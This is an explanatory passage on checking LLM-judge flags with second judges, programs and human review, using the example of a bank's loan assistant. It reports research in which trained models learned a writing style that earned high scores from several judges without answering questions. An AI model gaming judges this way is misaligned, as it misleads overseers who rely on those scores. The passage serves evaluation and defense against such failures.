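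The simplest safeguard is to send flagged responses to a second judge that played no part in the search. In the example with 67 flags, suppose the second judge has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. It would confirm about 16 of the 18 bad responses and only two or three of the 49 good ones, so 87% of the confirmed flags would be correct. If it instead repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, it would confirm about 25 good responses, and only 40% of the confirmed flags would be correct.

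Judges do share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same problem when they trained models to write responses that a judge would score highly and checked progress with a second, stronger judge. When the first judge scored without reasoning, its scores kept rising while the stronger judge's eventually fell.

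When the first judge reasoned before scoring, the scores from both judges rose. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that one model had learned a way of writing that got high scores from both judges without answering the question. Rewriting the stronger judge's instructions didn't stop this, and the responses also scored well with a third judge on a public benchmark. The first judge had been trained on the stronger judge's reasoning, and models trained against reasoning judges without that training did not get high scores from the stronger judge. A second judge is therefore most useful when it has as little as possible in common with the first.

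A program is often even better when the rules allow one. For example, it can calculate a loan's monthly payment and compare the result with the assistant's figure.

Human review is practical once the judge has narrowed the list. At two minutes each, reading the 67 flagged responses would take a little over two hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. The reviewer should also read some responses that the judge passed, since it missed two bad ones. This check is weak when failures are so rare, because a random sample of 100 from the 933 unflagged responses would have about an 80% chance of missing both.

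Reviewers need to check the search's results as well as ordinary traffic, because the judge may err much more often on the inputs that a search selects. Repairing the assistant can also change the judge's error rates. Fiedler advises evaluators not to apply one set of error rates to two models without justifying it, and a repaired assistant may write differently enough to raise the same concern. The Hungarian bank would need people to label a fresh sample of the repaired assistant's replies before it compared failure rates from before and after the repairs.
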